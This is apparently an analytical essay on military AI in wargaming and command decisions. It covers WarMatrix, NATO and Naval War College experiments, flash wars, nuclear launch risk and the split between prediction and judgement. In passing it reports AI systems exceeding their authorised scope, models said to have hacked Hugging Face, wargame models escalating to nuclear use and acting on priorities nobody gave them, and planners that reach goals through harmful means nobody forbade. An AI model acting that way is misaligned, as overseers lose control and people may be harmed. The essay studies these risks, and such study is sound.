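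In slides titled *WarMatrix*, the Air Force claims that more than 150 users "demonstrated" a cut of 70 to 80 per cent in the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans. The slides don't show how anyone measured this, and the baseline is uncertain. The slides give 12 to 18 months for a traditional wargame, but *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports that Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, had said six months to a year. A cut of 75 per cent would leave three to four and a half months on the slides' figures, and one and a half to three on Lawhead's. A two-week event could not show either saving without a comparable game prepared in the old way.

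GE 26 also shows how human decisions set the pace of a wargame. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force had been looking for simulations that ran 10,000 times faster than real time. In two weeks, the GE 26 participants played a little over six days of game time, which is slower than real time. That pace is acceptable in a game meant to make people think, but a faster simulator would do little to speed up their discussions.

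The Air Force is nevertheless committed to WarMatrix. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the software company Code Metal had won an $80 million contract to modernise it, after $17 million for the first usable version. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* criticises the Pentagon for not systematically analysing what its wargames achieve or requiring standard reports of their costs and results. Until it does, most of the evidence on whether such purchases improve decisions will come from the organisers' accounts.

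### Playing the enemy

An AI opponent can be useful even if no one would trust it to command friendly troops. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that his staff would use the same tools to explore plans for both sides. He also suggested building AI "personas" of commanders to bring some of the confusion of war into games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). But he warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

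A test set in an invented Arctic crisis shows why that warning matters. An off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries, to test whether it could pursue consistent aims over several turns in a way experts would find realistic. It put coherent pressure on the attachés through economic coercion and deniable operations. However, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* found it weak at representing leaders' psychology, friction between institutions and the volatile, personal decisions typical of Russia in a crisis. A player who practises against it might learn to handle a more orderly Russia than the real one. ARI calls the general danger "negative learning", in which players take false lessons from a flawed game. Panda and Reddie's objection that wargames played by models produce data about models describes the same problem in terms of research.

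NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tried AI in almost every role at once. In its experiment *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, held on 28 November 2025, language models first played a complete wargame without people. The story they produced was coherent, but they made what the centre called "critical procedural failures". A model might, for example, describe a convincing counter-attack by a battalion that has no fuel left.

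People then joined the game, and the AI explained the rules, interpreted what players wanted to do and helped decide the results. It taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. For a third run, the organisers put the rules into a structured format, and the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports "significant improvements" in compliance and clarity. The paper gives no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Even so, NATO's leaders have asked for more AI, according to Magnuson's *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (2026). The alliance has already used it on a small scale to help organise a major exercise.

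### Finding what mattered

*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, a November 2026 paper by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk of the US Naval War College, gives the most candid account of AI as an adviser. It describes what went wrong as well as what worked in Global 21, a game the college ran for the Pacific Fleet with over 700 participants over nine 20-hour days.

A set of simulations called Virtual Wizard helped work out which ships each side could find and track. Analysts searched the game's records for findings with the help of an AI system called MAGE and several language models. They also drew up their own findings separately and compared the two sets.

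Virtual Wizard made the results of searches more accurate, but it needed exact courses, speeds and timings, which admirals planning a campaign don't normally supply. The college therefore appointed Battle Watch officers to set these details within the players' orders. The new tools also required more computers, space and staff, including people who could tell whether a model's results made military sense.

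The AI tools could summarise individual documents accurately without giving an accurate picture of the whole game. They did not reliably identify which decisions mattered, because a small decision may prove important only several turns later, once the enemy has responded. Compton and colleagues concluded that the tools were better at describing the game than at judging it.

The records caused part of the trouble. Umpires referred to the same ship by its name, its hull number or a three-letter code, and the evidence for a single decision could be spread over slides, spreadsheets and notes. Compton and colleagues recommend giving each unit one identifier and recording each decision with its time, reason and result. They limit their findings to the tools available on a secure network and the data from Global 21, so a newer model with cleaner records might do much better. The staff college and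 the NATO centre also got better results after people had organised the information for the machine, which suggests that this preparation offsets some of the work AI saves in analysis.

### When the adviser is usually right

All this assumes that the adviser makes mistakes people can catch. Critics object that the arrangement becomes unstable as the adviser improves. Suppose the model at the staff college had been right in its last nine disagreements with the supply officers. On the tenth, everyone in the room would expect the officers to be wrong, probably including the officers themselves. Each override would look like an error, and a commander who kept making them would look bad at her job. She would still have the formal right to overrule the model, but less and less reason to do so.

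Some features that militaries want from these systems could make this worse. WarMatrix's record of decisions helps analysts learn from a game, but in a headquarters it could add to the fear of blame that pushes commanders towards the machine's plan. Bob Chalmers of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, quoted in RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), wants AI to explain itself so that commanders have "appropriate confidence in their new AI subordinates". Officers can use a clear explanation to spot a bad assumption, but they can also drop a justified doubt because the explanation is persuasive.

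WarMatrix's planned roles are not fixed either. In January 2026 Lawhead said it could adjudicate games "instead of humans", three months before the Air Force promised that human judgement would stay central. The Air Force's roadmap adds AI-generated courses of action and a mode called "User vs AI". None of this proves that the Air Force intends to delegate command, because replacing an umpire is different from replacing a commander. But Lawhead also wanted the system to help squadrons plan and simulate "tonight's mission", and officers who had come to trust it in games would carry that trust into operations.

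### Dividing roles by type of decision

Defenders of the adviser model can reply that the commander's authority never depended on her being the better planner. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient, but the patient may still refuse it. Generals know more about fighting than the ministers who decide whether to go to war. If a government assigns decisions by type rather than by skill, an AI adviser can become much more skilled without gaining any new authority.

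Armed forces already separate advising from deciding among people. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 2026 US experiment in which Air Force battle managers prepared information about space and cyber operations that they had no authority to carry out. Preparing it better would not have given them that authority. In Global 21, the Battle Watch officers could choose a ship's speed but had to stay within the players' orders. Compton and colleagues make a similar distinction for software. They think it belongs in adjudication where physics matters more than judgement, such as determining whether a sensor detects a ship.

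A rule for dividing decisions between software and commanders in real operations could depend on whether anyone can check the answer against a measurement, whether a later order can undo the decision, and whether the decision trades one thing the government values against another. The garrison's water consumption is measurable, so software can calculate it. The supply ship's route can be changed for most of the voyage, so a commander might let software adjust it within set limits. Whether forty soldiers on a rock are worth a confrontation with Red depends on what Blue values. A perfect record on water and routes would not qualify the software to answer that question, and a commander who rejected its recommendation would not be miscalculating.

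This answers the objection well for the choice of aims, but less well for the forecasts behind that choice. Blue's government also needs to know whether Red will back down, and a machine might eventually predict that better than any diplomat. The government would then have good reason to accept the forecast. It would be left to decide only how much risk to take, which is still a real decision but a smaller one than most leaders think they are making.

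Sorting the decisions by level is also difficult. In Global 21, it took several analysts to work out which decisions came from commanders and which from the Battle Watch, and the order to send the frigate belongs to both levels. Blue could require a minister's approval before any warship comes within range of Red's coast. The rule would stop the software from starting a confrontation while trying to deliver water. It would also delay every escort until someone reached the minister, and with four days' supply left on the island, officers would soon ask for an exception.

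## The argument that competitive pressure makes delegation dangerous

Blue's officers would soon stop using the island's escort-planning software if it made poor decisions. If its decisions were excellent, they would want an exception to every rule that required a minister's approval, and Red's officers would want the same from their own government. Some people fear the adoption of AI because they accept that it may come to decide better than commanders do. They worry even about systems that pass every test, because a military can't rehearse against the enemy's real software. Scharre told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a military may think its own machine works very well and still not know how it will interact with the other side's.

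### The battlefield singularity

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) traces the idea that war could become too fast for people to an article by Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing, published on China Military Online on 18 March 2016. Chen expected combat to speed up until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain could no longer cope with events. People would then have to "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines", in the translation given in Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Humans would still plan, command and hold final authority, but would take no part in most individual decisions.

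Chen wrote in the spring that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to Kania, that match led to high-level seminars in the Chinese armed forces, and influential strategists took it as proof that AI could help command a war. But Kania found no agreed doctrine, and some Chinese officers warned that AI was not all-powerful. The habit of keeping decisions at the top could encourage or discourage the use of AI, because a general who distrusts his subordinates may prefer a machine to them or may refuse to delegate to the machine as well. Chen's article shows that the idea was being discussed, but it is not evidence of a Chinese plan.

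Scharre treats the singularity as a danger to avoid. He fears that people would lose control of a war's course as well as its tactics. A government might still choose whether to start fighting, but then be unable to limit the war or end it when it wished.

He doesn't expect this soon. In the interview he put anything like a singularity 30 or 40 years away, and he expected AI to draft more of the courses of action in perhaps 15 to 20. The drafting may come sooner than that, since the Air Force's roadmap for WarMatrix already includes it. He also thinks physical limits will remain. Missiles may need 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles might last several hours, and a ground invasion would still take days. He makes an exception for cyber operations, where the attack itself can take seconds.

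### Flash wars

On 6 May 2010, thousands of American securities lost as much as 15 per cent of their value within minutes and then rebounded. Staff of two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account of this "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the report describes how a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

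There were too few ordinary buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading the same contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, and the fund's program sold in proportion to volume. To use invented figures, if ordinary trading came to 10,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 900. If the high-frequency traders pushed the total to 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared.

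Scharre calls the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash a "flash war". Suppose Blue's software answers any rise in Red's alert level with a rise 1.2 times as large, and Red's software answers Blue with a rise 0.9 times as large. Each exchange multiplies the tension by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it doubles in nine exchanges. If Red's multiplier were 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and the tension would die away. Whether the crisis grows depends on both multipliers, but Blue can measure only its own in tests.

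Diplomats can provoke each other in the same way, but if each exchange takes a day, nine exchanges leave nine days in which someone may call the other side. Two programs that each reply in ten seconds would complete nine exchanges in three minutes.

The comparison with the stock market has several weaknesses. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation of the crash did not convince everyone in the industry. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel with military AI but accepts that the cause of the crash has not been definitively established. Trading programs can also complete a deal in milliseconds, whereas a frigate needs hours to reach the island, so leaders would often have time to call it back. Flash wars are most plausible where weapons act about as fast as software decides, as in cyber attacks or fighting at very short range. The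 comparison also understates the harm a flash war could do, because share prices recovered after the crash, whereas sailors' deaths would be permanent.

Markets can also remedy a crash by pausing trading. At 2:45:28 that afternoon the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on turning it off. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return, though it had an interest in praising its own safeguard.

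Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that stock exchanges have. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but no one has that power over two countries at war. One side can still calm a crisis without the other's agreement. If Blue limits its software to matching Red's moves, its figure falls from 1.2 to 1, the product falls to 0.9, and the crisis fades. But if Red really is attacking, the limit leaves Blue's forces less ready. Competition matters so much to this argument because a government that fears a surprise attack will be tempted to remove the limit, even though it would have calmed a crisis caused by a false alarm.

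Another reply is that people already blunder into wars without machines. Supporters of automation told the Center for Public Integrity that fast computers might make fewer mistakes than humans. Even if they do, war could become more frequent if automation also leads to more dangerous encounters. Suppose human commanders have ten such encounters a year and turn five in a thousand into a war, which gives one war every 20 years. If machines turn only one in a thousand into a war, but their faster patrols and responses produce a hundred encounters a year, there will be a war every ten years, twice as often as before, even though each encounter is five times less likely to start one.

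### Less time and more reason to strike first

Speed is most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how faster conventional fighting could make a government fear losing a war, or its own leaders, before it has time for a considered decision. It would then plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, before the reported missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to launch them. Either choice leaves less time to discover that a warning is false.

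AI could also make nuclear forces look easier to destroy. Drones might follow missile trucks continuously, and sensor networks might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has more reason to use them first. James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, similarly argues in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that AI could lead nuclear powers to escalate without intending to.

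A calculation shows how this fear reduces the confidence a leader needs before launching. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to a warning being real, *F* the loss from launching on a false alarm, and *W* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Launching looks better when *p* × *W* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *W*). With *F* = 90 and *W* = 10, she has to be more than 90 per cent sure. If she believes the attack would destroy nearly all her missiles on the ground, *W* might rise to 60, and the threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

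The belief does not have to be true to matter. Horowitz doubts that AI will make such an attack feasible, because the attacker would have to find the missile trucks, pass on their positions and hit them all before they moved. Scharre agrees that one is very unlikely to work, but points out that the defender may feel vulnerable anyway. He thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to American drones, satellites and other technology.

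Better information could have the opposite effect. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives a leader more minutes to think, and clear pictures of a rival's bases make a surprise attack harder. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's invasion and Washington used their findings to persuade European allies that it was coming. This is good evidence that information can prepare governments for a war, but weaker evidence that it prevents one, since Russia invaded anyway.

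More data can also mislead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. Scharre says KGB agents' superiors judged them by how much information they sent in, so the agents supplied bogus reports. A better algorithm would have received the same reports.

Another reason for calm, according to Horowitz, is that militaries want weapons that work and don't like to give up control over them. He concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, and expects the answer to depend on how safe each country thinks its nuclear forces already are. Confident countries have little reason to gamble on AI, but North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, and so might Russia, which relies on nuclear weapons partly because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. American caution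 is therefore weak evidence of how a more frightened government would act.

### What Petrov's decision can show

Scharre uses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a 1983 missile warning as a malfunction, to test the idea of putting a machine in such a post. Petrov drew on knowledge that was not on his screen. He knew that the satellite system was new and that new Soviet technology often failed. He also thought a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles. After the radar operators told him they saw nothing, he still put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent.

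Scharre said an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". Rodriguez objected that today's language models contain a good deal of information about nuclear strategy and might well have identified five missiles as too few. Scharre agreed that they might, but questioned how reliably they would do so. No one has records of real surprise nuclear attacks to use for training or testing a model, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data.

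The Petrov case shows that a warning system can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and that a person with outside knowledge can catch the failure. A rule that launched missiles whenever the satellites reported an attack would have been disastrous that night. But some of Petrov's checks are easy to automate. A program can check satellite reports against radar and give less weight to a newly installed sensor.

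A program might even have been more sceptical than Petrov. If a system always detects a real attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent. During a crisis, a real attack might be as likely as one night in 1,000, which would raise that chance to about 50 per cent. A machine can easily do this calculation, but the result depends almost entirely on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody can measure.

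One good decision also doesn't show how people generally behave. Another officer on duty might have passed the warning on. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. His story is best read as an argument for keeping someone in the chain of command who can doubt the whole system and has the time and permission to do so. Horowitz warns that a military confident in its AI might remove such officers, or that the officers might trust the machine too much to question it.

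Scharre suggests a different use for AI in the same room, a system trained only to argue that a warning is false. It might raise the possibility that someone has loaded a training tape, that the object is a research rocket or that the sensor is broken. The officers would know that the system was trained to argue one side, so they would not mistake its argument for a balanced estimate.

### The same mistake on both sides

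Two human staffs usually misread a crisis in different ways, and the calmer one may give the other time to recover. Two AI systems might make the same mistake if their developers trained them on much of the same public text, bought the same commercial model or copied one another. If each system has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a rescue operation near the island for the start of an attack, and their errors are independent, both make the mistake in 0.25 per cent of cases. If they have exactly the same flaw, both make it in 5 per cent of cases, twenty times as often.

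Tests inside one country may not reveal the problem. If Blue checks its software by playing it against a second copy, both copies will classify the rescue as an attack, and the matching results will look like confirmation. Human umpires could catch the error only if they read the original reports rather than the systems' summaries.

Similarity could also help, since two systems that both tend towards restraint may avoid a war more easily. Rival powers will probably use different models, too, and secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring how similar they are. The twentyfold increase is therefore the worst case for these invented figures. The narrower practical lesson is that a second opinion from a similar model adds less safety than it seems to.

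### An order carried out too literally

A commander's stated goal leaves out most of what she wants. Blue's commander told the software to keep the garrison supplied and not to fire first. The software might order the frigate to push a Red cutter aside, because a collision doesn't break the rule against firing first. If she added a rule against collisions, the software might instead jam the cutters' navigation in a crowded strait. A more capable planner finds more ways to reach the goal, including more that nobody thought to forbid.

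Scharre notes that people can work with much vaguer orders. A captain told to "use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war" will not know exactly where the line is, but she understands what her superiors fear. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would grasp the consequences in the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A defence ministry that found a similar fault during a war, when a rival was already using its own system, would find it much harder to delay deployment.

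Human officers also exceed their orders, sometimes disastrously. But when one captain misunderstands an order, the other captains may read it correctly. If the same software directs every ship, it can apply the same misreading to the whole fleet before anyone reports the first collision.

### Losing the people who could take over

Pausing or shutting down the software is useful only if people can command without it. If a ministry has cut the posts where officers learned to plan, the people supervising the software may still be able to switch it off, but they will be worse at doing its work.

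This changes how many accidents a government will put up with. Suppose Blue loses 9 from accidents its AI causes, and would lose 6 by going back to its human staff while they are still well trained. Blue should switch the AI off. Ten years later, with few good planners left, Blue would lose 10 by going back, so it would do better to keep the same dangerous system. An enemy who learned this could attack the software, knowing Blue had little to replace it with.

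Armed forces can slow the loss by holding regular exercises without AI and promoting officers who do well in them. But these exercises use money and time that a rival may be spending on better software, and they look wasteful as long as the software works.

### Orders that need fewer people

Hill and Gerras list an autocrat's fear of his own soldiers as one motive for adopting military AI. Horowitz explains that automation could ease this fear because a few loyalists at a central post could direct robotic forces to do what once took thousands of people, and a nuclear launch would require the cooperation of fewer officers.

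Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each of whom independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If software that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance that the order gets through rises to 81 per cent. Real officers influence each other, so one refusal may encourage more, or fear may stop anyone from refusing. The same reasoning applies to an elected leader who wants to stay in office after losing an election.

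The same officers can also obstruct lawful orders. Nuclear planners call this problem the "always/never dilemma", because the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Each additional person who has to agree makes unauthorised use less likely, but also makes authorised use less certain. A dictator who automated command would still have reason to fear a coup. Autocrats often keep several rival forces so that no single general can overthrow them, and a single command system would give that power to whoever controlled its software.

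### The decisions this camp would reserve for people

Scharre doesn't want people to approve every military action, and thinks autonomous weapons may make sense in some areas of the battlefield. He would give AI tasks for which developers can collect good data and measure success. Software could learn to tell whether a man in an alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

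Decisions about nuclear weapons are the clearest case for human control. Scharre wants all the nuclear powers to agree to it, and Horowitz proposes a similar rule for launch decisions that would still let AI help recognise incoming missiles. Scharre also wants people to control how wars escalate and end. In the island dispute, Blue's ministers would decide whether to strike the battery on Red's mainland and when to accept a ceasefire, but the software could shoot down a missile already heading for the ship.

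Reserving the last decision for humans may not be enough if machines have made all the earlier ones. A fictional account published by the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018) describes a flash war between the United States and China that kills millions in under two hours. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Each believes it is defending itself against an imminent attack, and the leaders authorise the nuclear exchange themselves.

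## The argument that strategic judgement cannot be handed over and the race is overstated

Both supporters of adoption and those who fear it assume that a machine might one day make better strategic decisions than a government. Other critics doubt this, because no forecast can determine what a country should fight for. Some also doubt that states are in an arms race over military AI. The first doubt could be right and the second wrong, since governments could race to buy machines that were useless at strategy.

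### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that armies relying more on AI will depend more on people. When bread gets cheaper, demand for butter rises because people eat them together. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI, by making prediction easier, similarly raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that people need alongside predictions.

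They use both words in a narrow sense. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and dislike carrying one.

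In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon may hit the wrong target) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

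Sometimes a commander can make the judgement in advance. "Shoot down any missile heading for the ship" decides thousands of future cases, and the software only has to recognise the missile. This kind of automation concentrates decisions at the top. Where cases vary too much for such a rule, someone has to judge each one, and that person may be quite junior. The order to keep the island's garrison supplied without firing first was an attempt to judge in advance, and it failed because it did not account for the televised promise by Red's president.

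### What a blockade is worth

Suppose Blue considers blockading Red's main port until Red gives up its claim to the island. A model estimates a 60 per cent chance that Red gives in, a 30 per cent chance that nothing changes and a 10 per cent chance of war. Blue's ministers accept these odds and agree to count no change as a loss of 10 and a war as a loss of 200. If *V* is the value of success, the blockade's expected value is 0.6*V* − 3 − 20, so it is worth trying only if *V* is more than about 38.

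The defence minister puts *V* at 50 and wants to go ahead with the blockade. The finance minister, who sees the island as little more than a rock with forty soldiers on it, puts *V* at 20 and opposes it. A better model then lowers the estimated chance of war to 5 per cent and raises that of stalemate to 35 per cent. The threshold falls to 22.5, so the ministers still disagree. If the estimated chance of war fell to 1 per cent, both would support the blockade. Better forecasts can therefore end some arguments about strategy, but only by making one option look better on everybody's values.

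Easier prediction also creates more choices of this kind. A staff that once had time to study one blockade might receive forecasts for 200 versions, some quicker and some causing less hunger in Red's port. Someone has to decide how much hunger is acceptable to end the dispute a week sooner.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" the pinnacle of judgement in national security. He uses a standard model of war as bargaining, in which two states divide something both want and fighting is costly for each. A state can seek more power, lower costs, more influence or less uncertainty, but it can't fully achieve all four at once, and the model doesn't determine which should come first.

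### Values from a language model

Machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable only as long as machines cannot supply the judgement too. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before chatbots were in wide public use, and language models now produce something that looks very like judgement. A model could read Blue's constitution, its ministers' speeches and ten years of opinion polls, then propose a value for *V* with a page of reasons. Goldfarb and Lindsay might still call this a prediction of what Blue's people or leaders would say they want. But it fills in the number that the ministers were supposed to provide, and busy ministers might accept it. Johnson (2022) expected the line between machines' predictions and people's judgement to blur increasingly.

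*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes an experiment showing that models can act on priorities no one gave them. AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. In the first two versions, they set their own agendas and avoided war, even after the designers gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, so the results can't establish what causes escalation. But the first two versions show how a government that left its priorities vague might get some from the software without noticing.

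None of this settles whose values the model should apply. If 55 per cent of Blue's citizens would risk a war for the island and 45 per cent would not, a model can report the split and perhaps predict how it would change after the first ship sank. The figures don't show whether the majority should prevail, or whether the soldiers' families should count for more. Constitutions deal with such questions by naming who decides. A country could in principle name a machine, and the objection would then be that the country had no right to do so, not that the machine couldn't answer. So the claim that judgement *cannot* be handed over is too strong. Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction better supports the claim that a government which hands it over has given up something other than a calculation.

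### Where automation works

Lindsay's 2023 article also questions how well AI can predict in war. He argues that automation succeeds where institutions have already made a task orderly. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps and records of earlier trips. An army's supply of spare parts is similar, with catalogue numbers, standard forms and thousands of deliveries to learn from. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the dull parts of military work that most resemble peacetime administration.

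War lacks most of the orderly conditions that suit machine learning. Lindsay goes through eight that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable, including large sets of digital examples, clear feedback on whether the goal has been met, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Wars are rare, governments quarrel about their own aims, and enemies change their methods on purpose. If AI speeds up war, as both its supporters and its critics expect, it will also speed up the changes that make its training out of date. Lindsay thinks war most easily meets the condition of tolerance for error, although even this doesn't hold for nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

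His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. It would have to work the first time, against missiles and decoys that the enemy could alter on the day of battle. Ordinary military software became reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

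When an AI solves one problem well, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an adversary to respond by changing the problem. If Blue's software became very good at getting supply ships past coastguard cutters, Red could anchor fishing boats full of families across the channel. The software's record against cutters would then be of little use, and Blue would have to decide how much risk to civilians to accept.

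Red may also have trouble judging Blue's resolve from its use of machines. Fighting shows how much a country is willing to suffer, but sending robots doesn't, because it risks few of the country's own lives. Lindsay warns that an enemy who can't tell whether Blue is confident or afraid of casualties may attack civilians to find out. He cites research on Pakistan in which militants subjected to drone strikes tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. Using machines could therefore prolong the war even if they win each battle.

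Parts of this argument are now dated. The eight conditions describe systems that learn one task from many examples, whereas a language model can suggest a response to the fishing boats without having seen that trick before. Lindsay also said machine learning did badly at long chains of reasoning from background knowledge, and he quoted Kenneth Payne's prediction that "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." But Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) credits language models with sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises.

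The lack of feedback remains a problem because a model can write fluently about fishing boats and still be wrong, and nobody may find out until there is a war. But human commanders also have little experience of major war to learn from, and enemies surprise them too. Lindsay gives good reasons to expect AI to make bad strategic predictions, but to show that people should keep making strategic judgements, he would also need evidence that they predict better than AI.

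### Players who forget and hold grudges

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game as an expert does. In a matrix game, players say what they want to do and argue about whether it would work, instead of moving pieces under detailed rules. Her main reason, which is close to Panda and Reddie's objection to games played only by models, is that designers of professional games usually care more about how the players reached a result than about the result itself.

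She adds several ways in which models differ from people:

- A model has no grudge against the facilitator and no favourites among the players, whereas such feelings affect human decisions in games and in real conflicts.
- People forget things, in ways that researchers don't understand well enough to copy. A model draws on more information than any official has, which makes it a worse substitute for one.
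- A model looks for the best output for its goal, but people balance their interests against survival and a general need for stability.
- Models may break the rules or reveal secrets. Cohen points to OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asks how a planner could trust such a player to keep a confidential discussion private.

A model that doesn't forget or hold grudges is a poor substitute for Red's president, but those same traits would be useful in an adviser or commander for Blue. Cohen herself makes an exception for anyone who expects language models to replace people in strategic decisions, which is what supporters of delegation have in mind. Her doubts about rule-breaking do apply to a machine commander, and they matter more there than in a game. One hacking incident shows that a model can break the rules, but not how often one would do so in a headquarters.

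### Whether there is an arms race

"There is no AI arms race," Scharre wrote in 2021. He was using a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for comparable rivals whose competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The best estimate Scharre had, from Bloomberg Government, was that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

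That figure predates militaries' use of today's language models for planning. In November 2024 Lindsay, who is no enthusiast, described China and the United States as "investing heavily in military automation". This suggests that the figure is now too low, but Lindsay gives no growth rate, so the description doesn't show whether either country meets Wallace's definition. Scharre warned that AI spending is hard to calculate in any case, because the technology has so many uses and nobody can count AI systems as they count ships.

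Total spending is also a poor guide to whether states will delegate decisions. AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to $75 billion in one year to increase a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent on its own. Far cheaper software can change how a military makes decisions. The $80 million contract to modernise the Air Force's WarMatrix is about 0.01 per cent of such a budget. Two countries could automate most of their planning without coming near Wallace's threshold.

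Scharre still found the competition worrying, because he thought it fitted what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. When they respond, everyone may end up worse off. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

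His warning about skipped tests applies even without a rival close behind, as shown by the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The Pentagon continued the programme despite four crashes during development, which killed 30 service members in all.

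### Buying a machine with poor judgement

If Lindsay is right about strategic AI, a military loses less by being left behind. In the adoption game, suppose that adopting alone brings an advantage of 0.5 instead of 4, and that the side without the machine loses 2 instead of 6. Even with the low accident losses in the first row (*r* = 1, *R* = 3), each side then does better by not adopting, whatever its rival does. But governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so if both believe the original figures, both will adopt and lose 3 each.

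Lindsay gives reasons to expect this sort of mistake. Defence companies and the officials who run AI programmes gain a lot from each purchase, while the people who would suffer from a bad one are scattered and less organised. Most politicians can't check the technical claims. Excitement about commercial chatbots makes military versions look close, and each country's hopes for AI give the other a reason to invest. Parnas complained that people told him they knew the missile-defence software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research.

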